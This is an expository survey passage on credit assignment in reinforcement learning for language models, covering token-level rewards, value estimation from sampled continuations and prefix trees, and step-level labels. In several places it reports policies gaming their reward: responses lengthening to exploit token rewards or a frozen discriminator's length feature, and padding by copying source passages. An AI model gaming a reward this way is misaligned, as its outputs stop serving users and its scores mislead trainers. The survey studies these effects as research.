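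Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned a reward for each word directly. They assumed that the probability of an expert text grows exponentially with its total reward:

$$p_\phi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_t r_\phi(s_t, y_t)\Big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Training raises the rewards of real texts and lowers those of generated ones. The generator then maximises its total reward plus its entropy, a measure of how varied its output is.

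The entropy term appears to have made the generated text more diverse. On image captions, LeakGAN's output overlapped with the test set more than real captions did (0.914 against 0.836 on a version of BLEU that counts word pairs), probably because its output repeated a few safe patterns. When Shi and colleagues reversed the comparison to measure how well the generated captions covered the real ones, their method scored 0.868 and LeakGAN scored 0.790.

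The reward for a word does not include its effect on later words, so Shi and colleagues still sampled completions to estimate the future reward. Their training objective also depends only on each text's total reward, so it has the same ambiguity that Yang and colleagues described for preference pairs.

### Three rewards for an expert's answer

*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) introduced GOLD, which applies reinforcement learning to the demonstrations alone, without a discriminator or sampled text. The reward therefore has to make sense only on the demonstrations. Pang and He first trained a model $p_{\text{MLE}}$ to predict the next token of the demonstrations, and used its probabilities to estimate how likely a person would be to write each token. They then compared three rewards, which differ in how they treat a correct answer with unusual wording.

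| Reward | Definition | Effect of one rare word in a correct demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$-reward | 1 at the end of any demonstration, 0 otherwise | None, as all demonstrations earn the same |
| Log-probability | $\log p_{\text{MLE}}(y_t \mid s_t)$ at each token | Lowers the total sharply |
| Probability | $p_{\text{MLE}}(y_t \mid s_t)$ at each token | Earns almost nothing itself, but the other words keep their credit |

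Suppose a four-word answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.9, and a more common wording would have 0.5 in third place. Choosing the rare word lowers the sum of log-probabilities from −1.0 to −4.9, but the sum of probabilities only from 3.2 to 2.7. (Pang and He also set a floor of up to 0.1 under each probability, which softens the penalty.)

All three versions also multiply each token's update by the current policy's probability of that token, so unlikely tokens have little influence on training, even under the $\delta$-reward. GOLD trains only on the demonstrations, so correct answers that no expert wrote have no influence.

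On a task of writing questions about a passage, ordinary training reached a BLEU score of 14.2, while GOLD reached 15.0 with the $\delta$-reward, 15.9 with log-probabilities and 16.1 with probabilities. But perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out references, rose from 29 to 158 with the best of these rewards. The model wrote better questions but gave very low probability to many that people had written. Pang and He think this is acceptable for tasks such as summarisation, where one good output is often enough, but less so for creative writing.

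They also warn against using these rewards on text the policy generates. A model trained only on good text can assign high probability to bad text, and searching for its most probable output often produces an empty response.

### The token reward implied by fine-tuning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is next-token training on prompts and expert responses. They argue that SFT is also a form of inverse reinforcement learning, though trainers usually regard it as plain imitation, and that the resulting model therefore contains a reward for every token. They corrected this reward for length and used it on the policy's own text.

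A language model computes a number $Q(s,a)$, called a logit, for each possible next token $a$ and converts these numbers to probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

The same formulas describe the best policy in a version of reinforcement learning that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. There, $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward after choosing $a$, and $V(s)$ is the value of the prefix. Since appending a token leads to exactly one new prefix, $Q(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1})$. Substituting this into the first formula gives

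$$\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The log-probability of a token is thus a reward plus a change in the potential $V$, which is zero once the response is complete. To show that this reward explains the demonstrations, Li and colleagues use IQ-Learn, an existing inverse reinforcement learning method. Without discounting or a penalty on the size of the reward, the values in IQ-Learn's objective cancel along each response, leaving the log-probability of the expert's tokens, which SFT maximises.

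Many rewards $r$ satisfy the equation, because changing $V$ changes $r$ but shifts the total reward of every response to a given prompt by the same constant. The equation also does not explain how a model could improve on SFT. The SFT model is already the best policy for this reward plus the entropy bonus, so any improvement must come from changing the objective.

Li and colleagues make two changes. They leave out the entropy bonus, and they subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

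$$\hat r(s_t, y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

The subtraction gives a token a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. A rise in probability from 0.2 to 0.4 gives +0.69, and a fall from 0.2 to 0.05 gives −1.39. Without the subtraction, every token would have a reward of zero or less, and the policy could raise its total by stopping early. Models trained on preference pairs yield a similar log-ratio reward. The potential-based argument covers only the first term, however. Subtracting the second term changes which complete responses score highest, so only experiments can justify it.

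Li and colleagues illustrate the reward with a problem about a worker who earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that rate for 5 hours of overtime. They changed a correct solution so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens barely changed. This is only one edited example, but it shows token rewards locating an error, which a single reward for the whole response cannot do.

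They also prove that raising the learned reward raises the true one if the learned reward's error is small enough. The guaranteed gain in true reward is the gain in learned reward minus twice the maximum response length times the largest error on any token. For responses of up to 1,024 tokens, as in their experiments, an error of 0.01 per token could cancel a gain of 20 points in total reward, so the theorem offers little practical assurance.

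### Training on the recovered reward

Dense-Path REINFORCE starts training from the SFT model. The policy generates a response to each prompt, and the two frozen models compute $\hat r$ for every token. Each token's weight in the update is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response, with no discounting and no value network. A REINFORCE step then updates the policy, with clipping and a very small KL penalty.

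Li and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 prompts and responses from Open-Orca, a dataset whose responses come from other language models. They used the same prompts for reinforcement learning, so the policy got no new data. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's responses with those of the SFT model on instructions from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA. A tie counted as half a win.

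The other methods tested were SFT, SPIN, GSIL and sentence-level REINFORCE. SPIN treats each demonstration as better than the model's own response and trains on the resulting pairs. GSIL also combines demonstrations with the model's own responses, but treats the task as imitation. Sentence-level REINFORCE uses the same log-ratio reward as Dense-Path REINFORCE, but gives the total only at the end of the response. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, averaged over the three sets.

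| Model | SPIN | GSIL | Log-ratio reward at the end | Log-ratio reward at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53.8% | 58.6% | 59.7% | 61.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.8% | 55.2% | 54.8% | 57.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.4% | 56.0% | 47.9% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.3% | 59.4% | 62.7% | 64.1% |

On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, Dense-Path REINFORCE improved on SFT by between 0.2 and 0.5 points.

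The last two columns isolate the effect of density, because both methods use the same reward function and give each response the same total. Token rewards did better in all twelve comparisons (four models on three sets). The average gain was 1.4 to 2.6 points on three of the models and 12.4 on Mistral, where the sparse version did worse than SFT.

In principle, the two versions should give the same update on average, because token rewards only subtract the reward the response has already received, which acts as a baseline. Token rewards therefore add no information about which responses are good, but they reduce noise, which can matter a great deal in a short training run.

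The size of this benefit is uncertain. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs and used the same settings for all four models, so the result on Mistral could reflect one unstable run. On 500 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points, which is as large as most of the other gains.

For most of the models, the checkpoint mattered more than the density of the rewards. Without it, the win rate fell below 50% in eleven of twelve cases, which fits the prediction that the policy would learn to write responses that were too short. A checkpoint from about halfway through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked best. Earlier checkpoints inflated the rewards, and later ones were too similar to the final model to give a clear signal.

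Li and colleagues also tried to recover $r$ itself by removing the change in $V$ from the log-probability. This lowered the win rates by 1.8 to 8.9 points. One likely reason is that fine-tuning doesn't determine $V$, because adding the same number to every logit at a prefix changes $V$ but not the probabilities.

### Learning from demonstrations but scoring whole responses

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, had the opposite experience with token rewards. Their reward is also a log-ratio, but it compares the SFT model with the original pretrained model:

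$$R(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{pretrained}}(y \mid x)}$$

When Zhang and colleagues divided this reward among the tokens, the policy wrote longer and longer responses, and their quality fell. They found that almost every token received a reward of zero or more, while the reward for the token that ends the response did not stand out. The responses stopped getting longer when they gave the whole sum at the last token.

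The total reward for any response is the same under both schemes, so a longer response made of tokens with positive rewards still earns more. This contradicts the paper's explanation that the policy no longer had a reason to write more. The difference probably comes from PPO. With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward at the end reaches early tokens almost entirely through the value network, so the policy may have learned the same incentive more slowly.

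The choice of baseline may explain why Li and colleagues did not report the same problem. A pretrained model has not learned the style of the demonstrations, so most tokens in that style earn a positive reward. A checkpoint from halfway through SFT has already learned much of it.

The sparse version let Zhang and colleagues train on prompts without demonstrations. They fine-tuned on Tulu-v2, a collection of 326,000 examples, and then ran PPO on prompts from another dataset. The learned reward carried over to these prompts, but it did not improve every skill. Mistral-7B's average over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 to 32.4, whereas extending SFT from two passes over the data to six lowered it to 24.2. LLaMA3-8B's instruction-following accuracy rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, but its accuracy on graduate-level questions with step-by-step reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%.

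Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, returned to a discriminator but restricted its inputs. Their method, PARED, describes a finished response by eight features, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. A logistic model learns to separate demonstrations from the policy's responses using these features, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the logistic model's estimated probability that the response is a demonstration, and the policy is trained on this reward with GRPO.

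One test of PARED used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 4,000 demonstrations, which GPT-5.1 had written for either adults or children. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone won 79.0% of comparisons with the original model, excluding ties, and adding PARED raised this to 85.8%. Training on pairs that treated the demonstration as the better response won 82.0%, and directly maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after SFT won 73.8%. With a Gemma model, maximising those scores did better than PARED, winning 75.9% against 61.8%. One language model judged all the responses, so part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences.

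Because the features have names, Wiliński and colleagues could see how the policy exploited the reward. The discriminator had learned that longer responses were more likely to be demonstrations. When they froze the discriminator, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens and the win rate was only 58.1%. When they kept retraining it on the policy's latest responses, the average stayed near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7% even with a frozen discriminator. A reward for the whole response can therefore have the same length problem as Zhang and colleagues' token rewards.

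### A teacher that can score any prefix

A demonstration gives the expert's next token only while the response agrees with the expert's. If the trainer has a stronger language model instead of a fixed set of texts, that limit disappears. In on-policy distillation, which became a common way to train smaller models in 2025 and 2026, the policy writes a response and a teacher model computes the probability of each token given the policy's own prefix. The reward is

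$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

The expected sum of the token rewards over a response is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$, which is highest when the policy matches the teacher. This reward resembles the log-ratio of Li and colleagues but uses the current policy in place of the frozen checkpoint. The reward for a token shrinks as the policy approaches the teacher, which removes the incentive to keep moving the policy in the same direction.

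Suppose the policy is multiplying 17 by 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 350". If the policy gave "350" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the token's reward is −5.7. The policy then correctly adds 68 to get 418. If both models give that sum a probability of 0.95, its reward is zero, so the policy is penalized for the multiplication error but not for the addition that follows.

The teacher can score every token in one pass over the finished response, so the trainer doesn't need to sample completions. The trainer can also weight each token by its own reward alone. This reduces noise but adds some bias, as when Fu and colleagues credited each turn only for its own points.

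The trainer needs the teacher's token probabilities, which are unavailable from a service that returns only text, and the method is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer. The teacher's probabilities may also be unreliable after a prefix it would never have written. Even when they are accurate, a token gets a low reward if the teacher would rarely have chosen it, so a correct but unusual step can still lose credit. For preference-based alignment, the teacher must already behave as people prefer, and a set of comparisons alone does not provide such a model.

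## Estimating the value of a prefix from sampled continuations and prefix trees

Because a program that checks final answers can't grade an unfinished response, the trainer samples completions of it and grades those. If the policy completes a prefix ten times and gets the right answer seven times, the prefix has an estimated value of 0.7. SeqGAN estimated values this way from a discriminator's scores. With a verifiable reward, the trainer needs only a way to check final answers and enough computation to sample the completions, not a worked solution, demonstration or stronger model.

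### Completing each prefix several times

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used completions to label the steps of mathematical solutions without human annotators. A separate language model finished each solution eight times from every step. The soft label for a step is the share of these completions that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. They trained a process reward model on the hard labels and ran PPO with a reward from this model at the end of each step. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Mistral-7B reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 81.8% when a reward model scored only the whole solution. On the harder MATH problems, it reached 33.0%, compared with 31.3%.

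Hard labels can become less accurate as the number of completions grows. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions per step, but less accurate with more. One successful completion is enough for a positive label, so if the completer succeeds 10% of the time after a bad step, that step gets a positive label 34% of the time with four completions and 57% of the time with eight. The soft label avoids this problem because extra completions bring it closer to 10%.

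Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, dropped the reward model and estimated values during training, using the current policy as the completer. At each boundary between reasoning steps, the policy writes $K$ new continuations with final rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$. A step's credit is the difference between the estimated values after it and before it:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \hat A(\text{step}) = \hat V(s_{\text{after}}) - \hat V(s_{\text{before}})$$

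The response's actual reward serves as the value after the last step. Every token in a step gets the same credit, and the policy update uses only the original response, not the continuations. As with potential-based shaping, rewarding the change in value rather than the value itself means that the policy can't increase its total reward by adding steps that leave its chance of success unchanged.

This Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random samples, is correct on average for any $K$. Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine continuations per prefix by default and compared VinePPO with PPO on GSM8K and MATH, keeping the settings they had tuned for PPO. Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as a PPO iteration with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long with a 7-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy about 3 times faster with the smaller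 model and 1.5 times faster with the larger.

PPO and VinePPO differ only in how they estimate values, so the improvement suggests that PPO's value network makes errors. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured these errors against averages of 256 continuations. The network's predictions were within 0.05 of these averages for at most 65% of prefixes, compared with 70% to 90% for VinePPO. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, the network identified the best one only slightly more often than chance for most of training.

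VinePPO's value estimates are less accurate for prefixes that could still succeed or fail. With nine continuations, each estimate is a multiple of 1/9, so when the true value is near 0.5, the estimate falls within 0.05 of it at most about a quarter of the time. The high overall accuracy must therefore come mostly from prefixes that almost always succeed or almost always fail. Such prefixes are common, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success.

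The main obstacle to sampling continuations is the number of extra tokens. For a response with 20 equal steps, nine continuations from each boundary contain about as many tokens as 95 full responses. DeepSeek-R1 averages 23,000 tokens per response on the AIME, and at that length the continuations would add more than 2 million tokens for every response used in training. For this reason, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) left VinePPO out of their tests on long reasoning in *Segment Policy Optimization*.

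### Reusing responses that share an opening

GRPO already samples several responses to each prompt. When some of them begin with the same tokens, the trainer can average their rewards to estimate the value of that shared prefix, without sampling anything more. A prefix tree organises this calculation. Its root is the prompt, each node is a prefix, and it branches wherever responses that share a prefix have different next tokens.

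Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, built a training method called TEMPO on such trees. If $D(s)$ is the set of sampled responses that begin with prefix $s$, the estimated value of the prefix is

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{|D(s)|}\sum_{j \in D(s)} r_j$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses of three tokens each. ABC earns a reward of 1, while ABD, AEF and GHI earn 0. The prefixes of ABC then have the following values.

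| Prefix | Responses that begin with it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | ABC, ABD, AEF, GHI | 1/4 |
| A | ABC, ABD, AEF | 1/3 |
| AB | ABC, ABD | 1/2 |
| ABC | ABC | 1 |

A token's credit is the value of the prefix that ends with it minus the value of the prefix just before it, so A gets 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, B gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and C gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The same calculation gives the credits for the other responses.

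| Response | Reward | First token | Second token | Third token | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| ABD | 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| AEF | 0 | 1/12 | −1/3 | 0 | −1/4 |
| GHI | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |

Each total equals the response's reward minus the root value of 1/4, because the intermediate values cancel, as they do for exact advantages:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = V(s_{T+1}) - V(s_1) = R - V(s_1)$$

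This calculation sets the value of a finished response to its reward rather than to zero, so the final reward needs no separate term. The tree spreads that reward over the tokens without changing which responses score highest. It also gives positive credit to the first two tokens of ABD, even though that response failed, because the same tokens led to a correct answer in ABC.

TEMPO adds the change in value to GRPO's usual weight:

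$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{1}{\operatorname{std}(r)}\Big[\,r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\Big]$$

In the example, GRPO gives each token of ABC a weight of 1.73. TEMPO gives them 1.92, 2.12 and 2.89, so C gets the most credit. For ABD, GRPO gives each token −0.58, while TEMPO gives them −0.38, −0.19 and −1.73, so D gets most of the penalty.

GRPO already uses some of the information in the tree. Token A follows the same prompt in three responses, so its gradient has the same direction each time and its three weights add up to 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58 = 0.58. In general, if all tokens count equally in the loss, the weights on a shared token add up to the number of responses that share it, times the difference between the resulting prefix's value and the root value, divided by the standard deviation. GRPO therefore favours shared openings that do better than the prompt's average.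 TEMPO adds a comparison with the prefix just before the token.

### Making responses share more

The number of prefixes TEMPO can evaluate depends on how often independent responses happen to share an opening. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) creates shared prefixes deliberately. The policy first writes six responses to a prompt. In each response, the trainer finds the two tokens that the policy considered least likely, excluding those near the end, and the policy writes two new continuations from just before each of these tokens. This produces 30 responses with roughly as many generated tokens as 16 independent ones, because the new responses reuse the openings of the first six.

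A step in this tree is the text between two branching points. If $n(s)$ is the number of responses that pass through node $s$, the step that ends there earns

$$R(s) = \frac{\big[V(s) - V(\text{root})\big] + \big[V(s) - V(\text{parent})\big]}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

The first bracket compares the node with the average for the prompt, and the second compares it with the previous branching point. The divisor reduces the weight of steps that appear in several training responses. With the values from the four-response example, the reward for token B would be (1/4 + 1/6)/√2, or about 0.29.

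Guo and colleagues' method, SPO-tree, uses a fixed branching pattern. The policy writes six opening segments of equal length, extends each in six ways, and completes each of those in six ways, giving 216 responses. The value of an inner node is the average of its six children's values. A segment's credit is its own value minus the average for all six segments that share its parent. That average is the parent's value, so the credit is again the change in value across the segment. Each value estimate uses 36 completions for a first segment and six for a second. Guo and colleagues argue that using more completions for early segments suits reasoning, because the outcome is usually less certain early in a response.

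*LEAF* (Gerogiannis, Yegorova and colleagues, 2026) again merges independent responses, this time for models that translate recorded speech or answer questions about it. It compares eight responses at up to two positions, which it selects by looking for tokens to which the policy assigned low probability. At each position, it groups responses whose text so far is identical and ignores any group of one. It uses TreeRL's formula to assign credit to the spans between these positions. For the text after the last shared prefix, it replaces $V(s)$ with the response's own reward and omits the divisor. LEAF accepts graded rewards such as BLEU as well as right-or-wrong ones, but it needs a numerical reward for each response, which preference labels alone don't supply.

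Exact text matching works poorly for agents that act in an environment, because two attempts can word their reasoning differently and still take the same action. *PTGPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore merges attempts by state and action. It finds every point where any of eight attempts at a task reached the same state, and builds a tree of the actions that followed. An action's credit is the average return after it minus the average return before it. The same action can belong to several trees that start from different earlier states, so the method sums its credits across those trees and then adds the GRPO weight for the whole attempt.

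For example, two attempts at a household task might both open the fridge, but then one takes the right item and the other takes the wrong one. An earlier method, GiGPO, also groups attempts by state but compares their final returns directly, so opening the fridge would get positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in the other. PTGPO gives opening the fridge the same credit in both attempts and assigns the difference to the choice of item.

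### How much the trees improved training

The table gives one main result for each method. All scores are percentages except for LEAF's, which are BLEU scores.

| Method | Model and test | Trained without a tree | Trained with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeRL | Qwen-2.5-14B, average of six mathematics and coding tests | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| SPO-tree | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH500 with a limit of about 4,000 tokens | 75.2 | 82.8 |
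| TEMPO | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| LEAF | Granite Speech 3.3 2B, questions about recorded speech (LibriSQA) | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| PTGPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B, household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld) | 72.8 | 92.6 |

The baseline is GRPO in every row except TreeRL's, where it is reinforcement learning on 16 independent responses per prompt. Some of these gains come only partly from better credit assignment.

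TreeRL's gain depended on having more responses to train on. When Hou and colleagues used only 16 of the 30 responses in each tree, the average fell by 3.2 points, to slightly below the result with independent responses. Leaving out the comparison with the parent node lowered the average by 1.3 points. Branching produces more training responses from the same number of tokens, but sampling took about twice as long because the policy had to finish the first responses before branching from them.

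SPO-tree's advantage over GRPO shrank as the token limit rose, from 11.6 points at about 2,000 tokens to 7.6 at 4,000 and 0.8 at 32,000, where the untrained model already scored 83.8%. The policy seems mainly to have learned to reach answers sooner. SPO-tree also updates only tokens that the policy considered unlikely, and in a separate test on GSM8K this restriction alone raised GRPO's accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%. The full version of Guo and colleagues' method for short responses, which samples fresh continuations as VinePPO does, reached 56.7%. Some of SPO-tree's gain may therefore come from the choice of tokens rather than the tree.

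TEMPO needs no extra sampling, and it reached GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times faster on MATH and 1.6 times faster on a set of medical questions. But it is unclear how much it improves final accuracy. In the main comparison, with six responses per question, TEMPO beat GRPO by 4.6 points on MATH. When Tran and colleagues varied the number of responses from three to nine with the same model and dataset, the gain was only about 0.5 to 2 points.

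LEAF's baseline was fairly weak. Gerogiannis and colleagues trained both LEAF and the GRPO baseline with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. Earlier researchers had trained all the parameters of the same speech model with GRPO and reported a score of 44.9, only 0.9 below LEAF's. LEAF trained far fewer parameters, but its lead over this earlier result is much smaller than its lead over the GRPO baseline.

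PTGPO had the largest gain, 19.8 points, in results that Chen and colleagues averaged over three training runs. GiGPO, which groups attempts by state, reached 84.8% on the same tasks, so the grouping accounts for 12 of those points and PTGPO's tree of later actions adds the other 7.8. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the tree added 4.1 points to GiGPO's 91.9%. Building the trees took less than two seconds in iterations of about 210 seconds.

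These comparisons don't settle whether the same computation would be better spent on more independent responses, which requires a test with matched compute.

### Where the estimates break down

A tree helps only where responses share a prefix, and independent responses usually separate early. If two responses that have matched so far choose the same next token 95% of the time, they share 19 tokens on average. Even at 99%, they share only 99. Gerogiannis and colleagues found frequent overlap in their speech tasks, but 90% of the useful shared prefixes ended within the first 14 to 39 tokens, depending on the model and dataset. Prefixes that long are enough for answers of roughly 15 to 40 tokens, but they would cover almost none of a 23,000-token solution. TEMPO's experiments limited responses to 1,024 tokens. When every response separates at the start, TEMPO's added term is zero on almost every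 token, and the method behaves like GRPO.

Once a prefix has only one descendant, its estimated value is the reward of that response and stays the same until the end, so every later token gets zero credit. In the four-response example, H and I get no credit because GHI has already separated from the others at G. The token at the split gets the credit for everything that happens afterwards. If C and D were each followed by 500 more tokens, C would still get 1/2 and D −1/2, even if both were equally good and D's response failed because of an arithmetic error 400 tokens later. The split may also be only a difference in wording, such as "Let $x$ be" instead of "Suppose $x$ is".

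Experiments give conflicting results on how cautious a trainer should be about estimates based on few samples. LEAF scored 43.9 BLEU in a short training run with two comparison positions, but only 39.4 with four and 41.2 with eight. Gerogiannis and colleagues attribute the lower scores to estimates that rest on too few responses. With PTGPO, however, Chen and colleagues got 92.6% on the household tasks when they split any node with at least two attempts, and only 84.3% when they required eight. One possible reason is that an attempt has at most 50 actions, so fewer later decisions can distort the credit for an early one.

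Deliberate branching provides more descendants but can distort their average. Suppose the policy continues a prefix with X 90% of the time, succeeding in 80% of those cases, and with Y 10% of the time, succeeding in 20%. The prefix's value is 0.74. If the trainer makes half the continuations begin with Y, the plain average falls to 0.50. TreeRL can have this problem because it branches just before a token that the policy considered unlikely and keeps the original response. That token then begins at least a third of the completions from that point, even if the policy would write it only 1% of the time. SPO-tree avoids the problem by expanding every node the same way.

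*TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this kind of selection with weights. It samples several alternative actions for an agent, scores each by how much it raises the probability of the reference answer, and favours high-scoring actions when choosing which to continue. When it averages the outcomes, it weights each action by the inverse of its score. In the example with X and Y, the correct weights would be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for X and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for Y, which restores the average of 0.74. The correction is exact for a single selection with known probabilities but only approximate for a whole tree.

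Neither sampled completions nor trees help if the policy never succeeds. On the 382 hard problems that Fu and colleagues collected, almost every completion would receive zero reward, so nearly all prefixes would have the same estimated value and the steps between them would get no credit. Partial credit for matching a reference can still provide a signal on these problems.

Values also change as training changes the policy. A prefix that leads to success 20% of the time today may do so 90% of the time after the policy has learned the technique it needs. Math-Shepherd's labels came from a fixed completer, and its reward model became less useful for choosing solutions after the policy improved. Before reinforcement learning, using the reward model to choose among 256 solutions to each problem in MATH500 gave the right answer 37.3% of the time, compared with 35.1% for taking the most common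 answer. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 41.1% for the reward model and 42.3% for the most common answer. Wang and colleagues think the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved policy.

VinePPO and the tree methods avoid most of this problem by estimating values from new responses in each round of training. SPO-tree is a partial exception. It spreads the many responses to one question over several iterations to prevent overfitting, so some of its values were estimated from a slightly older policy.

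Even with an unchanged policy, restarting from a prefix may not reproduce the original situation exactly. Zhang notes that feeding the text back into the model does not restore the internal state of the first run exactly, and that an agent's environment has to be restored separately. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much their results differ. A difference in value smaller than this variation is weak evidence about the effect of a token or action.

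## Labels on individual steps and passages

A trainer can use sampled continuations to estimate the value of a prefix only if it can grade the finished responses. No program can reliably grade a research report or an answer to a medical question. But a person or another language model can read the response and judge its parts directly.

### Marking the first mistake

In mathematics, the parts are the steps of a solution. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed annotators a problem from GSM8K, a reference solution and a model's solution. The annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning one that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. All earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Each label thus records whether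 the solution contains a major mistake up to that point. The final dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, after the researchers removed about 20% of the data, mostly because annotators disagreed.

The researchers trained a process reward model on these step labels. To improve the policy, they sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there, then fine-tuned the policy on the results. The final system got 12.9% of answers wrong, about the same as the 12.7% for a version whose reward model had learned only from final answers.

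Uesato and colleagues also counted correct answers with at least one wrong step. One solution claimed that there are "2 days in a day" but still reached the right number of face masks. For each system that started from human-written solutions and used a reward model to choose its output, 3.4% to 4.4% of correct answers contained such errors, whichever labels the reward model was trained on. This may be because a reward model can learn to check steps even from final answers. When a reward model was trained on final answers, its scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

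Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels on the harder MATH problems. Annotators rated each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps such as valid but unhelpful suggestions. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Many of these were chosen because the current reward model scored them highly despite their wrong answers, so each of those contained at least one mistake that the model had missed. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

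The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. When Lightman and colleagues used it to choose among many solutions by a version of GPT-4, the chosen solution was right for 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models were trained on different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller test where both models were trained on the same solutions. These experiments show that step labels make a reward model better at choosing solutions, but none of them used reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether step labels also provide a better reward for training.

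### False, irrelevant and missing passages

Prose has no obvious steps, and it can go wrong in several ways at once. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark the errors in a model's answers to factual questions. The annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on whether a given sentence contained one. Wu and colleagues therefore trained three reward models that work on fixed units:

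| Reward model | Unit it scores | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole response | Any number | 0.3 |

Each score goes to the last token of its unit. If $T_j^k$ is the position where unit $j$ of reward model $k$ ends, the reward at token $t$ is

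$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\big(t = T_j^k\big)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

PPO then trains on this sequence. In the paper's illustration, a policy answers a question about boiling water at high altitude with a false sentence followed by a true one, both relevant. Without the KL penalty, the reward at the last token of the first sentence is −0.2, which is 0.3 for relevance minus 0.5 for the falsehood. The reward at the last token of the second is 1.1, which is 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness, and the reward at all other tokens is zero.

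These rewards do not cancel out over a response, so their weights affect what the policy is trained to do. A relevant, true sentence earns at least 0.8, so the policy can increase its reward by writing more of them. The relevance model limits this by penalising padding. Without it, responses became 76% longer as the policy copied large parts of its source passages.

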